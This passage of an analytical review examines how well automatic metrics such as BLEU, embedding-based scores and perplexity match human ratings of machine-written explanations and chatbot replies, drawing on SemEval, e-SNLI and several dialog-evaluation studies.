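| Text generator (T5) | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| Ranking model (TFR-BERT) | 0.72 | 0.93 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| Schema-based program | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.44 |

The automatic scores for completeness are 23 to 36 percentage points too low. They are at most half the expert scores, and less than a quarter for the text generator. For example, the program rejected an explanation of why a light bulb is the answer to a question about which object produces waves that can cross a vacuum. The gold explanation was that light can travel through a vacuum. The rejected one was that light travels *fastest* through a vacuum, which implies the same thing.

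Automatic scoring also penalised the two models unequally. The schema-based program, which fills in ready-made patterns of facts, scores well above the text generator on the automatic metrics, but in expert judgement the two are equal on completeness and the text generator is slightly better on relevance. A developer who trusted the automatic scores would have abandoned the text generator for no good reason. The person who judged completeness was on the team that built the models, which calls for some caution, but a science teacher who judged the same explanations agreed 89% of the time.

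Part of the gap in relevance arises because about two of the eight facts in a typical explanation had never been on the shortlist, so no teacher had rated them and the scoring program gave them no credit. The text generator may have lost the most because it worked without BERT, which helped to draw up the shortlist and also helped the ranking model and the schema-based program choose their facts.

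More money could fix this in principle, because forty million ratings is a finite number, and once somebody has rated a fact for a question, the rating applies to every explanation that uses the fact. Completeness, however, has to be judged for each combination of facts. If a question has 24 relevant facts (six gold ones and the 18 that the teachers added), there are 134,596 ways to choose six of them. At that rate, the 4,400 questions would have about 590 million candidate explanations, even counting only those with exactly six facts. Most of these would be useless, and someone would have to identify the rest.

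Even the list of relevant facts is imperfect, because a fact's relevance can depend on the other facts in the explanation. The teachers reported trouble rating a fact without seeing the rest. "Trees have roots" matters a great deal alongside a fact about what roots do to soil, but very little without one.

### Bad explanations that score well

*SemEval-2020 Task 4* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2020) describes a common-sense competition that provides evidence of the opposite failure. In one part, systems had to explain why a statement such as "John put an elephant into the fridge" makes no sense. The organisers calculated each system's BLEU score using three reference explanations per statement. They also had three crowdworkers score each explanation for 100 random statements from 0 to 3. An incomprehensible or unrelated explanation got 0, a mere negation or paraphrase of the statement usually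 got 1, a relevant explanation with small faults got 2, and a solid one got 3.

These are the eight systems with the highest BLEU scores, shown on a scale of 0 to 100. The human ranks are out of all 17 entries.

| Team | BLEU | BLEU rank | Human score | Human rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BUT-FIT | 22.4 | 1 | 1.84 | 4 (tie) |
| Solomon | 19.3 | 2 | 1.84 | 4 (tie) |
| KaLM | 18.5 | 3 | 2.08 | 2 |
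| panaali | 17.2 | 4 | 1.22 | 11 |
| JUSTers | 16.1 | 5 | 1.94 | 3 |
| cdjhz | 16.0 | 6 | 1.75 | 8 (tie) |
| JBNU | 15.9 | 7 | 1.80 | 6 |
| ANA | 15.7 | 8 | 2.10 | 1 |

The system that people liked best came eighth on BLEU. Among these eight, the Spearman correlation between BLEU and the human scores is about −0.08, so BLEU was no help in choosing between them. Over all 17 systems, however, the correlation is about 0.80, because the six systems with the lowest BLEU scores were also the six that people rated worst. Wang and colleagues conclude that BLEU is a poor guide to the human scores, above all among the best systems. The full table supports a milder verdict: BLEU picked out the systems that hardly worked, then failed to rank the rest. (Some of that failure is noise in the human scores, which are close together for most of the leaders.)

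*ANA at SemEval-2020 Task 4* (Perumal, Huang and colleagues, 2020), which describes the eighth-placed system, gives an example of what BLEU missed. For the statement "We use book to know the time", the system wrote "Book is not a timekeeping device". The references were that a book is for studying, that it can't show what time it is, and that books don't tell the time. The system's explanation is good, but its key words, "timekeeping device", aren't in any reference. It shares four of its six words with the references ("book", "is", "not" and "a") and one of its five pairs of neighbouring words. A system that merely repeated the nonsensical statement would do almost as well, matching four of seven words and one of six pairs.

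Repeating the statement is generally a strong strategy. Jon, Fajcik and colleagues (2020), in *BUT-FIT at SemEval-2020 Task 4*, tried it as a baseline and got a BLEU score of 17.23, enough for fourth place, even though "John put an elephant into the fridge" is worthless as an explanation of why he can't. Jon and colleagues, whose own system had the highest BLEU score, also compared four of their models by hand. The model with the second-best BLEU score had mostly learned to copy or negate the statement, and a model with a lower score came second in their human ranking.

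The references were part of the problem. The organisers had told their writers not to just add "not" to the statement, but Perumal and colleagues found that more than a third of the data contained negations. A system trained on such explanations learns to negate, and BLEU then scores it higher for matching references that do the same.

### How closely metrics follow human ratings

For *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) collected explanations of why one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Their first model's explanations had a BLEU score of 22.40 against two human references, and a third person's explanations scored 22.51 against the same two, so by BLEU the model explained as well as people do. But when the researchers read the explanations, they found only about 35% of the model's to be correct in cases where it had given the right answer, while a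 sample of the human explanations had an error rate of under 10%. They concluded that BLEU was unreliable for this task. Yet their two later models had BLEU scores of 24.14 and 27.58, and about 50% and 64% of their explanations were correct. BLEU ranked the three models correctly even though its absolute scores were meaningless, and much the same happened across the full range of systems at SemEval.

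Other researchers have correlated metrics with ratings of individual explanations. In *A Study of Automatic Metrics for the Evaluation of Natural Language Explanations*, Clinciu, Eshghi and Hastie (2021) asked people to explain three cause-and-effect diagrams and asked others to rate from 1 to 7 how informative and how clear each explanation was. In *e-ViL* (2021), raters judged whether each of 3,566 explanations written by models justified the model's answer to a question about a picture. The table gives Spearman correlations from both studies.

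| Metric | Diagrams: informative | Diagrams: clear | Pictures: all | Pictures: simpler questions | Pictures: commonsense questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| METEOR | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| BERTScore | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| BLEURT | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.13 |

BLEU-4, the usual form of BLEU, counts the runs of up to four words that two texts share. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, and METEOR matches individual words, including some synonyms. BERTScore and BLEURT rely on word vectors, also called embeddings. BERTScore compares the words of the two texts by their BERT vectors, and BLEURT is a version of BERT trained to predict human ratings.

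On the diagrams, the embedding-based metrics did better, as a pair of explanations illustrates. In one diagram, subsidy and harvest affect a product's cost, which affects whether people buy it. Raters found "Subsidy and harvest independently affect cost. Cost affects buys" informative (6 out of 7), if not very clear. They gave "The harvest and subsidy contribute to the cost, cost then buys??" only 2. BLEU on single words was higher for the worse explanation (0.28 to 0.06), while BLEURT was higher for the better one (0.56 to 0.30).

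The advantage is modest, though. For informativeness, BLEU on word pairs reached 0.33 and BLEURT 0.39. On the pictures, METEOR did as well as BERTScore. *Chain of Explanation* (2022) also found that embedding-based metrics followed human ratings better, for explanations of why a post is hateful. But in *Does External Knowledge Help Explainable Natural Language Inference?* (2021), BLEURT and BLEU scores for models trained on e-SNLI mostly rose and fell together.

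All the correlations in the table are well below the 0.70 that Reiter requires for even a medium correlation. For the diagrams, part of the shortfall is due to disagreement among the raters, since no metric can closely match noisy ratings. Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.38 for informativeness and 0.32 for clarity, even after Clinciu and colleagues had removed the explanations that raters disagreed on most.

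The weakest results are for the commonsense questions, which ask about scenes from films and often require guesses about what people are thinking or will do next. BLEU's correlation there is not statistically distinguishable from zero. *e-ViL* suggests that such questions have more good explanations. Asked why a girl in a picture is happy, one person might point to her big smile and another might say that her team has just scored. Embeddings help when two people give the same reason in different words, but they help much less here because the reasons are different.

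Newer studies don't settle whether embeddings are better than word overlap. *Claim Automation using Large Language Model* (2026), which evaluates text for processing claims rather than explanations in the strict sense, reports a Spearman correlation of 0.68 for BERTScore. It found that a model judge and another metric that compares BERT vectors agreed with people most consistently. *BenGER* (2026) found the reverse for answers to problems in German law. Across 45 answers graded by human examiners, the Pearson correlation was 0.70 for BLEU, 0.68 for ROUGE and 0.72 for METEOR, but only 0.32 for the similarity of sentence embeddings.

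Two things probably explain the law result. Legal answers have to use set terms, so an answer with the wrong words is often wrong. The examiners also graded against the same reference solution that the metrics used, and *BenGER* acknowledges that this makes some correlation expected. Raters judging a commonsense explanation, such as why a girl is happy, have no such reference. Longer legal answers also tended to do well on both word overlap and the examiners' grades, but controlling for length weakened the link between the two without removing it.

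Small differences between these figures are not very meaningful. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025) points out that studies of this kind use different tasks, different correlation measures and human judgements of varying quality, and that many of them have found inconsistent correlations or none. The law result shows that a metric based on word overlap can work for some kinds of reasoning, but these are the kinds with an agreed way to write the answer.

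### Adding references and grading facts

Using several gold explanations instead of one could fix the problem with automatic scoring when explanations are short. Jansen and colleagues cite one project that collected ten possible two-fact explanations for each question, of which crowdworkers accepted an average of 2.6. Another collected three explanations per question and gave a system credit for whichever one it matched best. With 24 relevant facts there are only 276 possible pairs, so a team could check them all.

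Using teachers' ratings only partly fixes the problem for longer explanations. Crediting facts that the teachers thought important raised the ranking scores by 3 to 14 points. But even with the ratings, the automatic relevance scores for whole explanations were 5 to 29 points too low. The completeness scores also used the ratings, which could remove minor facts from the gold explanation but couldn't add an alternative to it. Jansen and colleagues concluded that the ratings were mainly useful for training better models, and that comparing models still required substantial work by hand.

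Free text is even harder to score because there is no fixed set of facts to rate. SemEval had three references per statement, and copying the statement still earned fourth place. Cedro and Martens (2026), in *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, note that researchers who want an AI system to explain its own predictions rarely have any references. A phone assistant would have the same problem, since its users make up commands that nobody has explained in advance.

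## BLEU and word overlap as measures of dialog quality

People who evaluate dialog systems rarely run short of references, because the human reply to each message in a recorded conversation can serve as one. An evaluator can give a system the conversation up to that reply and have a program compare the system's reply with the human one. BLEU is the usual metric, but according to premise 2 it often fails to measure how good the reply is.

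### How BLEU works

BLEU starts from precision, the share of a candidate text's n-grams that also occur in a reference. A naive count would give full marks to the candidate "the the the the the the the" whenever a reference contains "the". Papineni and colleagues therefore clip the counts, so that an n-gram earns credit at most as often as it occurs in any single reference. Against "The cat is on the mat", the candidate gets 2/7 instead of 7/7. For each n,

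pₙ = (clipped n-gram matches) / (n-grams in the candidates),

where the program adds up matches and n-grams over the whole test set before dividing.

Precision alone favours short texts, since the candidate "of the" is 100% precise against a great many sentences. Recall, the share of the reference that a candidate covers, would be the obvious correction. But with several references it makes little sense, because a good translation uses one of their alternative wordings and leaves out the others. Papineni and colleagues use a brevity penalty (BP) instead. If c is the total length of the candidates and r is the total length of the references, taking the reference closest in length to each candidate, then

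BP = 1 if c > r, and e^(1 − r/c) if c ≤ r

BLEU = BP · exp(Σ wₙ log pₙ), summed over n = 1 to N.

With equal weights, wₙ = 1/N, the exponential is the geometric mean of the precisions. N is usually 4, and researchers write BLEU-2 or BLEU-4 to show which N they used.

BLEU uses a geometric mean of n-gram precisions, so the score is zero if any of them is zero. Papineni and colleagues expected this to be extremely rare in a test set of reasonable size, which is fair for 500 sentences of translated news. But a single chat reply of eight or nine words often shares no four-word sequence with the reference.

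Papineni and colleagues tested BLEU on English translations of Chinese news by three commercial programs and two people. Ten native speakers of English and ten of Chinese rated a sample of the translations from 1 to 5. BLEU's correlation with the average ratings was 0.99 for the English speakers and 0.96 for the Chinese speakers. Each correlation is based on only five data points, and both people scored at least twice as high on BLEU as the best program, so the gap between people and programs probably accounts for much of the correlation. Still, BLEU also ranked the three programs in the same order as the raters did. They suggested that others could adapt BLEU to summaries and similar tasks.

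Dialog researchers applied BLEU to replies by treating a reply as a kind of translation. Liu and colleagues describe a 2011 project in which Ritter and others used translation software to turn Twitter messages into replies. These replies scored higher on BLEU than those of programs that looked up existing replies, and human raters also preferred them. But unlike a translator, who has to keep the meaning of the original, someone who replies to a message decides what to say.

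### Three replies to one suggestion

In an example from Liu and colleagues, someone suggests going to see a movie. The reference reply is a refusal, "nah i hate that stuff let's do something active" (without punctuation or capitals, to keep the counting simple). The system gives a perfectly good reply that accepts the suggestion, "oh sure heard the film about turing is out".

Another candidate changes "hate" to "love" in the reference, so the speaker refuses to see a film because they love films. A further one keeps only the last four words, "let's do something active", which is a sensible answer on its own.

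| | "oh sure heard the film…" | "nah i love that stuff…" | "let's do something active" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single words | 0/9 | 8/9 | 4/4 |
| Pairs | 0/8 | 6/8 | 3/3 |
| Runs of three | 0/7 | 4/7 | 2/2 |
| Runs of four | 0/6 | 3/6 | 1/1 |
| Brevity penalty | 1 | 1 | 0.29 |
| BLEU-2 | 0 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| BLEU-4 | 0 | 0.66 | 0.29 |

For the incoherent reply, BLEU-2 is √(8/9 × 6/8) ≈ 0.82, and BLEU-4 is the fourth root of 8/9 × 6/8 × 4/7 × 3/6, or about 0.66. The short reply has perfect precision, but the brevity penalty lowers its score to e^(1 − 9/4) ≈ 0.29. So the incoherent reply scores far higher than the replies that make sense.

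A response can make even less sense and keep the same BLEU score, because BLEU checks word order only inside matching n-grams. The response can be cut wherever two neighbouring words don't appear together in the reference, and the pieces can go in any order. For example, "That stuff let's do something active love nah i" also has a BLEU-4 score of 0.66.

Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn (2006), in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*, calculated how many ways a text can be reordered without lowering its BLEU score. A text of k words with b matching pairs has at least (k − b)! such orderings. The reply about loving films has 3! = 6. One of their examples, an 18-word translation with 10 matching pairs, has 8! = 40,320, and some translations from a real contest had more than 10⁷³, though nobody would consider all of these equally good.

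Two other metrics, METEOR and ROUGE-L, combine precision with recall. METEOR also accepts shared stems, synonyms and paraphrases, while ROUGE-L allows gaps in the word sequence it matches. The incoherent reply scores 0.89 on ROUGE-L because its longest shared sequence with the reference covers eight of its nine words. Neither metric helps the reply about the Turing film, which differs from the reference in meaning as well as wording.

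Embedding metrics compare word vectors, and Liu and colleagues tested three. Greedy matching pairs each word with the most similar word in the other text and averages the similarities. Vector extrema builds a sentence vector from the most extreme value in each dimension of the word vectors, which gives distinctive words more influence. Embedding average compares the mean vectors of the two texts, the same calculation that CLUE uses to rank its chains. Because "love" and "hate" appear in similar sentences, they tend to have similar vectors, and swapping them may hardly change the score. Liu and colleagues suggest that these metrics mostly measure whether a reply is on the same topic as the reference.

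### How well the scores match people's ratings

To test the metrics, Liu and colleagues took 20 conversations from Twitter and 20 from Ubuntu technical support, with five replies to each. One reply was chosen at random from elsewhere in the data, a keyword program and a neural network each picked one from existing messages, a second neural network wrote one, and a person wrote the last. Volunteers from the researchers' computer science department rated how appropriate each reply was on a scale from 1 to 5. The table gives each metric's Spearman correlation with the ratings of the 23 volunteers whom the researchers kept. An asterisk marks correlations statistically significant at the 5% level.

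| Metric | Twitter | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 0.17 | −0.03 |
| BLEU-2 | 0.36* | 0.04 |
| BLEU-3 | 0.34* | 0.09 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.34* | 0.12 |
| METEOR | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Greedy matching | 0.21* | 0.05 |
| Embedding average | 0.23* | −0.14 |
| Vector extrema | 0.21* | 0.09 |
| One half of the raters with the other | 0.95* | 0.96* |

BLEU-2 correlated best with human ratings on Twitter, but the correlation seems to come largely from the many replies with a score of zero. This suggests that BLEU-2 could pick out some bad replies but was little use for ranking the rest. On Ubuntu, no metric correlated significantly with the ratings.

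The BLEU-3 and BLEU-4 figures result from smoothing, a common adjustment that replaces zero precisions with tiny positive values. Without it, nearly every reply would have scored zero, and even with it only four examples scored above one billionth on BLEU-4. These tiny scores still ranked the replies in roughly the same order as BLEU-2, and Spearman correlation depends only on order. The Pearson correlation, which depends on the size of the scores, fell from 0.39 for BLEU-2 to 0.14 for BLEU-4 and was no longer significant. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend BLEU-2 for anyone who insists on using BLEU for dialog, though they say the longer versions might do better on a larger test set.

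Removing punctuation and stopwords (very common words such as "the" and "is") lowered BLEU-2's correlation with human ratings on Twitter from 0.36 to 0.20, so part of this correlation came from punctuation and words with little meaning. BLEU-2 scores also varied with length. Replies within about six words of the reference's length averaged 0.074 and the others averaged 0.042, although people rated the two groups almost the same (2.66 and 2.57).

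Two Twitter replies illustrate the remaining errors. In one conversation, someone asked about a stadium's capacity and got an answer. The raters liked the system's reply, "makes sense. thanks!", but BLEU and the embedding metrics gave it low scores because the reference expressed thanks in other words. In another, someone felt sadder than ever and offered to tell the story. The system replied "i'm just so happy for you!!!!!!!" The raters strongly disliked this reply, but the embedding metrics gave it a high score, perhaps because the vector for "happy" is close to the one for "welcome", which was in the reference.

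This study is small for how heavily it is relied on. With 100 replies, the usual approximation gives a range of about 0.18 to 0.52 for BLEU-2's true correlation on Twitter. The real uncertainty is somewhat greater because the replies came in groups of five, each group responding to the same message. But the whole range is below the 0.70 that Reiter requires for a medium correlation. The choice of replies should also have helped the metrics, because the replies ranged almost evenly from random to human-written, and large differences in quality are the easiest to detect.

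The systems date from 2016, and modern ones write far better, but that doesn't obviously make BLEU more reliable. People had written four of the five replies to each message, so most of the bad replies were fluent but unsuitable, like most bad replies from modern chatbots. The study also leaves out perplexity, so it supports only half of premise 2. More seriously, it used one reference per message, though Papineni and colleagues designed BLEU to work with several.

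### Adding more references

Extra references are easy to commission for translation, because several translators can work from the same text, but a conversation happens only once. Galley, Brockett and colleagues (2015), in *deltaBLEU*, searched 29 million Twitter exchanges for ones that resembled each of their 2,114 test exchanges, and took up to 15 replies for each as extra references. Many of these replies didn't fit, so five crowdworkers rated each one, and the researchers converted the ratings to weights from −1 to +1.

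One conversation is about two cousins who got excited because they mistook someone for the singer Rihanna. The original reply, which says that the cousins were very disappointed, has a weight of 0.6. A reply from a different conversation, which says that the whole thing feels like the past now, has a weight of 0.8. The reply "The weather in russia is very cool" has a weight of −0.7.

DeltaBLEU multiplies each match by the weight of the best reference that contains the n-gram. With those three references, a system would gain 0.8 for the word "very", which is in all of them, and lose 0.7 for "russia". To get the precision, DeltaBLEU divides the total by the highest total possible if all the candidate's n-grams had matched the best reference. If every weight is 1, the result is ordinary BLEU.

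For their test, Galley and colleagues paired up seven systems and checked whether the difference in the metric matched the difference in human ratings. They averaged over blocks of 100 replies and used n-grams of one and two words. These are the Spearman correlations:

| References | BLEU | deltaBLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Original reply only | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Replies with a weight of at least 0.6 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
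| All replies | 0.32 | 0.48 |

Adding references helped ordinary BLEU a little, until they included bad ones, which it couldn't distinguish from good ones. DeltaBLEU improved by using the bad references too, but its best result is still low by Reiter's standard, even with 100 replies averaged at a time. It is also an odd defence of automatic metrics, because the improvement comes from human ratings of the references. Galley and colleagues acknowledge that they move part of the human evaluation into the metric, where developers can reuse it. If raters can't judge replies accurately, their mistakes will also affect deltaBLEU's scores.

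Gupta, Mehri and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References*, paid crowdworkers to write new replies instead. They collected four for each of 6,740 points in DailyDialog, a set of everyday conversations. With the original reply, this gave five references, and they scored a system's reply against the one it matched best. In a sample, other workers judged 92% of the new replies and 95% of the originals appropriate. The researchers then had five people rate each of 500 replies, from four systems and a human, to 100 of the conversations.

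| Metric | One reference | Five references |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| METEOR | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Vector extrema | 0.19 | 0.28 |

All the Spearman correlations rose, and BLEU, which had shown no correlation before, now showed some. But even with roughly 27,000 extra replies, the correlation was only about 0.2, lower than BLEU-2 reached on Twitter with one reference.

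An example from Gupta and colleagues suggests why adding references helps so little. Someone calls the emergency services to report a break-in. The original reference is a question about when it happened. The four added references are questions about whether anything is missing, whether anyone is hurt and whether the burglar is still in the house, and a promise to send someone. Each added reference covers one more idea but doesn't help to score replies based on ideas that nobody thought of. "Are you somewhere safe?" would be an excellent reply, but it has no word in common with any of the five references. Three more translations of a sentence, by contrast, mostly add new ways of saying the same thing.

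More references also create more accidental matches. Callison-Burch and colleagues point out that a candidate can match fragments from several references and get credit for all of them, even if they don't belong together. In the break-in example, the nonsensical reply "When anyone was still inside right away?" would score quite well because it combines fragments of different references.

### Tasks with few ways to answer

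Liu and colleagues suggest another way to keep BLEU useful: apply it only where the system has little choice about what to say. In some dialog systems, one component decides on the content, for example that a restaurant is cheap and serves Thai food, and another puts it into words. The second component's job is much closer to translation, so they expect BLEU to follow human ratings better there, but they note that this would have to be tested.

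The idea is plausible because BLEU followed examiners' grades fairly well for German legal answers, which have to use set terms. *Text Generation* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026), a review of 257 papers, also advises limiting metrics of this type to constrained tasks, such as extracting passages from a text.

The Ubuntu results show that a technical subject doesn't make a task constrained. The right answer to a technical support question often includes a particular command or file name. Liu and colleagues think this hurt BLEU's performance rather than helped it, because the systems seldom produced the exact term. There may also be more ways to respond to a technical problem than to a casual tweet.

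BLEU might be adequate for checking a phone assistant's confirmation that a reminder about an umbrella is set for tomorrow morning, because there are only so many ways to word it. The assistant could explain how the reminder keeps the user dry in many ways, and Arabshahi and colleagues wanted human raters for that part of the conversation.

### Comparing whole systems

Low correlations on single replies would matter less if BLEU's errors cancelled over a large test set, as they partly do in translation. But even in translation, the correlations vary widely. Reiter lists BLEU's correlations with human rankings at ten successive translation contests, all for news in German and English. They range from 0.12 in 2008 to 0.90 in 2013 for German to English, and from −0.43 in 2009 to 0.83 in 2013 for English to German. Most of the high correlations are from the later contests, though some of the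 change may come from a switch from Spearman to Pearson correlation in 2014. If BLEU can vary this much on one pair of languages and one kind of text, a high correlation on one set of dialog systems is weak evidence that it will correlate well on another.

Part of the instability may come from the mix of systems. At a 2005 contest in translating Arabic, the entry that people rated best came sixth of seven on BLEU. Callison-Burch and colleagues explain that it was the only entry with human help, from English speakers who chose among machine translations of each phrase and edited the result. The other six were similar statistical programs, most of which their developers had tuned to maximise BLEU. BLEU accounted for 87% of the variation in people's ratings of how much of the meaning the translations conveyed among those six (R² = 0.87), but only 14% when the seventh was included.

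Callison-Burch and colleagues then trained a statistical translation program on only 1/64 of the available data, so that its BLEU score was just above that of Systran, which translates by hand-written rules. Three judges rated 300 sentences from each program, and their ratings showed that BLEU had greatly underestimated Systran. The researchers concluded that BLEU is suitable for tracking broad changes to one system or comparing systems of the same type, but not for comparing systems that work in radically different ways.

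This is a problem for dialog research, where such comparisons are common. For example, Liu and colleagues' five replies came from programs that retrieve sentences written by people, a network that writes its own, and a person. Gupta and colleagues mention that comparison with a single reference may also favour systems that give dull replies made of common words, such as "I don't know", another bias that a larger test set wouldn't remove.

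The most direct evidence comes from *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (2022), which compares word-overlap metrics with human ratings of whole systems that hold open-ended conversations. It finds no strong positive correlation for any of the metrics. Noisy ratings probably don't explain this, because when the researchers collected the ratings a second time, the systems' results correlated at 0.969 with those from the first round. The ratings may still measure the wrong thing, even though they are repeatable.

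Premise 2 is right about BLEU for open-ended conversation, and the evidence is stronger than "It is debated" suggests. BLEU fails on single replies with one reference, does only slightly better with five, and hasn't been shown to rank different kinds of dialog system. It is safer to use as a quick warning that something has broken when a developer changes one setting in one chatbot. Reiter makes a similar distinction for translation, accepting BLEU for diagnosing problems during development but not as the main evidence for a paper's claim that a system works.

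### Why dialog papers still report BLEU

Dialog researchers have kept using BLEU despite all this. *Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation* (2020) lists the metrics in 20 recent papers on open-ended conversation, and 14 of them used BLEU, twice as many as used perplexity. This was four years after Liu and colleagues urged researchers to stop using it. BLEU was also the most common metric in the dialog papers that Yang and colleagues analysed, which run to 2025, and the German law study mentioned above shows that researchers in other areas were still reporting it in 2026.

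Yang and colleagues call this "metric inertia". They attribute it partly to old datasets, which usually come with a single reference, making a quick comparison easy. Habit seems to matter as well. In a sample of 50 papers on text generation, researchers who used BLEU said what quality it was supposed to measure only 12% of the time. Those who did named different qualities, including coherence, relevance and how much of the content a text preserves.

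BLEU often isn't the only evidence. Yang and colleagues count 133 dialog papers that report BLEU and also had people rate fluency, so readers of those papers can discount the metric. For open-ended tasks, they advise treating BLEU as a secondary baseline and adding metrics such as BERTScore that reward similar meaning. Such metrics would help with the stadium reply, which expressed the reference's thanks in other words, but much less with "Are you somewhere safe?", which differs in meaning from every reference.

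BLEU scores from different papers are not always comparable. *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation* (2024) warns that what researchers report as "BLEU" is several incompatible metrics, depending on the settings and the software. Scores also depend on the number of references. In Papineni and colleagues' test, the same person's translations scored 0.35 against four references and 0.26 against two. Punctuation can change the score too. If a program counts the two commas and the full stop in the movie example as words, the BLEU-4 score of the reply about loving films rises from 0.66 to 0.73, although the reply is unchanged.

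## Perplexity as a measure of dialog quality

Premise 2 covers both perplexity and BLEU, but the evidence so far concerns only BLEU. The two metrics have little in common. A developer needs a chatbot's replies to compute its BLEU score, but not to compute its perplexity.

### How perplexity works

A language model goes through a text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and gives a probability to every token that could come next. Perplexity depends only on the probabilities of the tokens that did come next. If the text has N tokens and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to token i, then

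perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ).

Suppose a reply has four tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The product of these is 1/64, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 64, or about 2.83. This is the same perplexity as choosing between 2.83 equally likely tokens at each step. The lowest possible perplexity is 1, which a model gets if it gives every token in the reply a probability of 1.

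Perplexity has no upper limit, and a single token with a probability of zero makes it infinite, however well the model predicted the rest. Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019), in *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation*, describe a perfect model that loses the ability to produce one of the test sentences. Its perplexity becomes infinite, though nobody talking to it would notice a difference.

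Perplexity also depends on how the model divides text into tokens. If a second model splits the same reply into two tokens and gives it the same total probability of 1/64, its perplexity is the square root of 64, which is 8. Both models predicted the reply equally well, so perplexities are comparable only between models that use the same tokens.

Developers like perplexity because measuring it takes almost no extra work. Standard training already lowers its logarithm on the training text, so they need only recorded conversations that the model hasn't seen.

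### Predicting people and scoring replies

Researchers use perplexity to evaluate both dialog models and the replies that systems write, and the two uses are easy to confuse. They evaluate a model by computing how well it predicts what people said next in recorded conversations. They evaluate a reply by having a language model compute how probable it is, and this need not be the model that wrote the reply.

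For the umbrella command, a researcher could measure how well the assistant predicts a person's explanation, such as "You'll have it with you when the rain starts", or how probable the assistant's own explanation is. "The umbrella gets wet, so you stay dry" could easily have a low perplexity because it uses common words in a normal order, even though it doesn't explain anything.

Perplexity on human replies has an advantage over BLEU because a model that spreads its probability over several good replies gets some credit whichever one the person chose.

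In late 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* and Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* discussed perplexity as a measure of AI models' general capability. Evidence about general capability doesn't settle whether a chatbot gives good replies, or vice versa.

### Why good prediction can produce dull replies

Suppose people answer a question with "I don't know" 10% of the time and with each of 90 specific answers 1% of the time. A model that predicts people perfectly has exactly these probabilities. If each answer counts as one token, its perplexity is about 79, and no model can do better on average. Yet its most probable answer is "I don't know", so a chatbot that always gives the most probable answer would say "I don't know" every time.

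The fault lies in decoding, the step that turns probabilities into a reply. If the chatbot picks answers at random according to their probabilities, rather than always choosing the most probable one, it will say "I don't know" 10% of the time, as people do. Many systems use a method between these two. They raise each probability to the power 1/t, where t is called the temperature, and rescale the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.7, the chatbot says "I don't know" about 23% of the time, and at 0.5 about 53%. Its perplexity is 79 in every case, because researchers normally compute it from the original probabilities.

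Raters who see one reply at a time may also miss the problem, because "I don't know" is often a reasonable reply. Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) point out in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* that it becomes a bad one when a chatbot gives it on every turn.

### The citations behind premise 2

Arabshahi and colleagues support premise 2 with two papers from 2016. One is the study of BLEU by Liu and colleagues, who left perplexity out of their tests. They wanted metrics that don't rely on the chatbot to evaluate itself. They also noted that researchers don't compute perplexity for each response, and can't compute it for programs that retrieve existing replies, since these don't assign probabilities to words. These reasons explain why perplexity didn't fit the study, but they don't show how well it tracks quality.

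The other paper is *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation* (Li, Monroe and colleagues, 2016). It says that how well BLEU and perplexity correlate with "true response quality" is "widely debated". Arabshahi and colleagues use almost the same words, but they write that it is debated *that* the metrics often fail. This odd phrasing probably comes from turning an open question into something closer to a finding. Li and colleagues cite Liu and colleagues' study and the one on deltaBLEU, so the citations lead to no test of perplexity.

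Li and colleagues didn't use either metric for their own chatbot, because they wanted to keep conversations going rather than predict the most probable next reply. Chatbots of the time tended to get stuck, and in one of their examples two copies of a chatbot do little but exchange "See you later". To address this, they had two copies talk to each other during training and rewarded replies that were easy to answer, added something new and fit the conversation so far.

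Half of that reward's weight is on how well the reply fits. A program computes the fit partly from the average log-probability that an ordinary chatbot gives to the reply's tokens, which is the negative logarithm of the reply's perplexity. Li and colleagues therefore used a version of perplexity to train their chatbot, although they chose not to evaluate it with perplexity.

They then had people compare the new chatbot with an earlier one designed to avoid dull replies by favouring those closely tied to the user's message. Three judges compared each pair of outputs. The first two tests each covered 500 single replies, and the third covered 200 simulated conversations.

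| What the judges compared | New chatbot better | New chatbot worse | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single replies: general quality | 40% | 36% | 24% |
| Single replies: ease of answering | 52% | 23% | 25% |
| Five-turn conversations: general quality | 72% | 12% | 16% |

In a footnote, Li and colleagues report BLEU scores of 1.28 for the new chatbot, 1.44 for the earlier one and 1.17 for an ordinary one. BLEU ranks the earlier chatbot first, though the judges greatly preferred the new one's conversations. This counts less against BLEU than it seems to, because BLEU scores single replies, and the judges saw little difference between the chatbots at that level. Li and colleagues also remark in the footnote that BLEU is highly correlated with perplexity in text generation, but they give no perplexity figures. That remark is the closest either cited paper comes to evidence against perplexity.

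### Perplexity and human ratings in Meena

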